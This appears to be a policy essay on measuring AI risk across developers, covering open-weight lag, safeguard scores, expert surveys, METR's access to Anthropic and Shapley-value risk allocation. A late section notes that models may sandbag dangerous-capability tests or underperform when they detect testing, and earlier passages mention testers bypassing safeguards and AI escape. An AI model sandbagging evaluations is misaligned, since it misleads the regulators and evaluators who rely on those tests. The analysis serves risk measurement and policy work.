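| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Developers carry on because their rivals would | Only as a broken promise | Pace of progress across all developers |
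| Race model | Close competition leads developers to take fewer precautions | Partly, if companies disclose how they test | Number of developers and pace of progress |
| Open-weight release | Anyone can run a capability months after a careful company develops it | Only in the publisher's grade | Open-weight lag and defenders' time to deploy protection |
| Widespread adoption | Institutions stop needing people | Hardly | Society's capacity to absorb harm |
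| Bank supervision | Many institutions fail together because they share a weakness | No | Dependence on shared components |

Assessing some harms requires none of these quantities. A company's grade can adequately cover containment failures, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

### What each quantity measures

Counting the developers above a capability threshold requires choosing a dangerous task, such as completing AISI's simulated network attack, and recording how many developers have a model that can do it. The task must stay the same from year to year, because if the threshold rose with the frontier, the count might never change even as more companies gained the ability to cause harm. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI already test models from several developers and could publish a regular count, but neither seems to do so. European law comes close. It requires developers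 to tell the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 training operations, but the size of a training run is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

The open-weight lag is the best measured of the seven. Several groups publish estimates, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Most published estimates cover general ability or hacking, so they are little help in predicting how soon a model that can help design a virus will be free to download. A useful measure would give a separate lag for each dangerous capability.

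To measure safeguards on the weakest available model, a tester would find which model with a given capability has the protections that are easiest to defeat. The AI Safety Index lists safeguard scores for several models side by side but does not use the lowest one. Users can remove the refusals from open-weight models, so once an open-weight model has the capability, the lowest score drops almost to zero and stays there. From then on, it would be more informative to record how much the most capable poorly protected model can do, because that can keep increasing.

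Defenders' time to deploy protection runs from the first warning of a danger until most people exposed to it are protected. For a software flaw, this includes writing the fix, distributing it and waiting for users to install it. For a new disease, it can take much longer. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccine backed by a large trial about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. Software companies can often see how many users have installed an update, and security firms publish figures on their own customers. A national cybersecurity agency could combine these data into a regular estimate of deployment time for hospitals, power companies and government offices.

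This time matters most in comparison with the open-weight lag. Suppose the lag for some hacking ability is five months and defenders need eight. Attackers can then run an unmonitored model against unprotected systems for three months. Either speeding up the defenders or delaying the open models by three months would close that gap.

The pace of progress is how much more capable models become in a year, compared with a fixed earlier period. Epoch AI and others track it for released models, but they usually can't see the models that companies use only internally.

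Dependence on shared components is the degree to which important services would fail together because they use the same model, cloud provider or software. One way to measure it is to square each supplier's share of users and add up the squares. If 40% of a country's hospitals use one AI model and 30% use each of two others, the result is 0.34, which is roughly the chance that two hospitals picked at random use the same model. If the second and third models are both adaptations of one open-weight model, that model's share is 60% and the result rises to 0.52. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that flaws in a few widely used base models can cause many products to fail together. Banks in the European Union must already keep registers of their technology suppliers, and supervisors use these registers to help identify the critical suppliers. Hospitals and public offices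 could keep similar registers of AI models.

Society's capacity to absorb harm is the hardest to define, because it has no natural unit. A measure of it might include the proportion of DNA orders that sellers screen, the number of hospital beds a country can free in an emergency, and how long a payment system could run without AI. An office could test for gradual loss of human influence by switching its AI off for a day to see whether the staff can still do the work. This would be more direct than looking at labour's share of income. Governments collect some of this information for other purposes, but they would have to decide how to combine it.

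### Why an average can mislead

Suppose three equally capable models are scored by the percentage of dangerous requests they refuse, and they score 90, 90 and 20. The average is 67. An attacker who can choose among them will use the third. If the first two scores rise to 100, the average rises to 73, but the attacker can still use the third model, which is no more likely to refuse than before.

Williams and colleagues pointed out in their study of competitor clauses that not every attacker will find the weakest model. Some will use whichever model they already have, and the leaders' improvement stops more of those attackers.

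Accidents also depend on which models people use. Suppose the same scores show how often each model avoids a dangerous mistake when a user asks for medical advice. The two leaders have 50% and 45% of users, and the weakest model has the other 5%. The table compares two ways of improving safety.

| | Average score | Requests that succeed on the weakest model | Requests that succeed on a model chosen at random | Dangerous mistakes across all users |
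|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 90, 90 and 20 | 67 | 80% | 33% | 13.5% |
| Leaders improve to 100 | 73 | 80% | 27% | 4.0% |
| Weakest improves to 50 | 77 | 50% | 23% | 12.0% |

Improving the leaders cuts dangerous mistakes by 70%, while improving the weakest model cuts them by 11%. The right measure for accidents that grow with the number of users is therefore an average weighted by each model's use. The simple average in the first column gives a model with 5% of users the same weight as one with half of them.

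For loss of control, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one developer fails, because a single escape could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Every developer adds to that chance, so neither the average nor the lowest score is a suitable measure.

### Expert surveys, reviews and government tests

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is the largest attempt to put probabilities on AI's risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

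For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that current practices would continue, and again assuming that governments and organisations would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average chance of catastrophe the experts assigned to four of the most serious risks.

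| Risk | Current practices continue | Cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Of these four, competition fell by the largest proportion, more than half. That suggests the experts thought governments and companies could do something about it. But the survey described the efforts in a single sentence, so different experts may have had very different policies in mind.

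These figures do not give the total chance of a catastrophe. Under current practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 - 0.9^18, or 85%. If the experts were mostly imagining the same few events under different headings, the total could be little higher than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The headings do overlap, since an AI-assisted biological weapon could come under both of the first two. Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask for a joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

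The definition of catastrophe matters just as much. The survey counted anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Part of the gap between the survey and the tournaments may also come from who answered, because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. Repeating the same survey every year would probably be more useful than debating one year's estimate, because a change in the answers would be easier to interpret than a single result.

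The International AI Safety Report 2026 reviews the evidence on each kind of risk and the defences against it, but does not combine this evidence into an estimate of total risk.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) comes closer to regular measurement. It describes two years of tests on more than 30 models and covers hacking, biology, safeguards and the gap between open and closed models. AISI's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took them about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The report's results would contribute to three of the seven quantities (safeguards, open-weight lag and pace). AISI tests models, so it is less well placed to measure things like how quickly a hospital installs an update.

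The Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors, made resilience a fourth main area of research in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Under the open-weight framework, resilience also affects the decision to release a model. A developer should judge how much danger the release creates by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it could do without its safeguards. Society's resilience determines how much danger is acceptable, so whether the same model is safe enough to release could change from year to year.

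This is a sensible way to think about total risk, but the framework provides no scale for resilience and asks developers for an overall judgement. It also refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every country at once, so a developer in a country with good defences could easily overestimate how well the rest of the world would cope. The framework leaves out loss of control and systemic risks because its contributors found no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse.

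### What METR found inside Anthropic

Outsiders depend heavily on companies to learn how fast AI is progressing. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

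The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the factor was 1.4. Data on internal models also made a difference. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

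A doubled pace may also understate how much the research process has changed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure. Better models come from more computing power and better methods. Growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, so methods must have improved faster still, perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' output must have risen by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.

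Cotra's final guess is about ten times, because each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and the calculation is very simple. Still, the result is close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did not want to help its competitors by revealing confidential information. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

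Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing the details of a faster method could speed up every other developer. The company also gave METR more access than developers usually allow. But the public had to rely on METR's judgement for the most important evidence, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

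A measure of the whole system would need similar data from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the leading Chinese developers. The Singapore Consensus says that researchers have yet to develop even basic measures of how far AI has automated AI research, such as how much of the work people still do and whether safety research is keeping up.

Companies might share more if a trusted body collected their figures and published only the combined result. METR did something similar for the risk that AI agents deliberately cause harm inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, and METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing a joint one. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. Combined figures protect secrets only if enough companies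 take part, because when an average covers just two companies, each can work out the other's number from its own.

Without such a body or a legal duty, the public may learn very little. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for mentions of the same 24 risks. Almost no companies acknowledged competition as a risk. Among the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample included only publicly traded companies, so it left out several leading developers.

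### Spurious precision, gaming and responsibility

A single number for total risk would probably be spurious, because someone would have to decide how much a shorter open-weight lag counts against faster patching, with no record of past catastrophes to check the answer. The quantities can still be useful separately. Risk has very likely risen, however the quantities are weighted, if more developers pass the threshold in a year, the open-weight lag shrinks and defenders are no faster than before. When the quantities move in opposite directions, a government would have to judge the total, which is harder, and it could reasonably give a wide range with its reasons.

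Companies may also try to influence the figures. A developer could train its model to do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities to stay below the threshold. Some models may underperform without being told to, if they detect that they are being tested. One developer's deception would distort a count across fifteen companies less than it would distort that developer's own grade. But if a high count led to stricter rules, all fifteen would have a reason to keep it low. Keeping the test questions secret would help, as would running old and new tests side by side for a year whenever the tests change.

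Publishing some of the quantities could be dangerous. Many would-be attackers don't know which model has the weakest safeguards, and they could find out from an official ranking. The body that runs the tests could publish the lowest score without naming the model, and give the details only to the model's developer and the government.

The most practical objection to a system-level measure is that nobody has a duty to act on it. If open-weight models go from trailing the best closed models by six months to trailing them by four, no company has broken a rule. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share responsibility, it can end up that none of them takes it.

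Climate policy has the same difficulty, since no single company is responsible for the world's temperature, but governments can still measure and regulate each source of emissions. *Unmitigated?* cites research finding that after the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% compared with similar European companies. Governments could use AI's total risk to tighten the requirements for every developer when the quantities get worse, much as bank supervisors raise the countercyclical buffer. To require more of the companies that add most to the danger, they would also need a way to divide the total risk among them.

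### Dividing the total between companies

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing a joint result among the parties that produced it. To apply it to AI companies, we would add them to the market one at a time and record how much the total risk rises with each addition. A company's Shapley value is the average rise when it is added, taken over every possible order. The values add up to the total risk. In 2010 Borio and two colleagues applied the method to the risk that banks pose to the financial system.

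Suppose company A's model would create a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe if it were the only one available, and company B's would create a 4% risk. With both on the market, the risk is 5%. This is less than the sum of 6% because some attackers could do the same harm with either model.

| Order of arrival | Added by A | Added by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
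| B, then A | 1 point | 4 points | 5 points |
| Shapley value (average) | 1.5 points | 3.5 points | 5 points |

If each company reported only its marginal risk, with the other's model as the baseline, A would report 1 point and B would report 3, leaving one point that neither reports. This gap grows when the models are closer substitutes. If either model alone would create a 4% risk, and both together would also create 4%, each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. The Shapley value assigns 2 points to each, so neither can use the other as an excuse, as the owners of the five asbestos mines tried to do.

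Marginal risk can also assign too much. If attackers need both models to do any harm, and the two together create a 4% risk, each company's marginal risk is the full 4 points, so the two marginal risks add up to 8 points. Each company's Shapley value is again 2 points.

A government could use these values to set a levy, an insurance requirement or the strength of the safeguards it demands. In the first example, suppose B improves its safeguards until its model alone would create a 2% risk and the two models together 3%. B's share falls from 3.5 points to 1.5, while A's stays at 1.5. B gets the whole benefit of its improvement, so it has a good reason to make it.

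The method has some awkward results. If ten companies sold interchangeable models that together created a 4% risk, each would have a share of only 0.4 percentage points, so a company's share can shrink because other developers enter the market. The values also measure contribution, not blame, so a careful company with a billion users could have a larger share than a reckless one with a thousand. And if A and B are the only parties in the calculation, the method assigns them all the risk that comes from hospitals and power companies failing to install updates.

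The biggest obstacle is the information it needs. Someone would have to estimate the total risk for every combination of companies, including many that have never existed. Two companies form four combinations, counting the one with neither, but ten form 1,024. Researchers struggle to rank even banks by the risk each one adds, and they have far less data on AI. With estimates that rough, a government would probably do better to sort developers into two or three broad groups than to charge one company for 3.5 points and another for 1.5.
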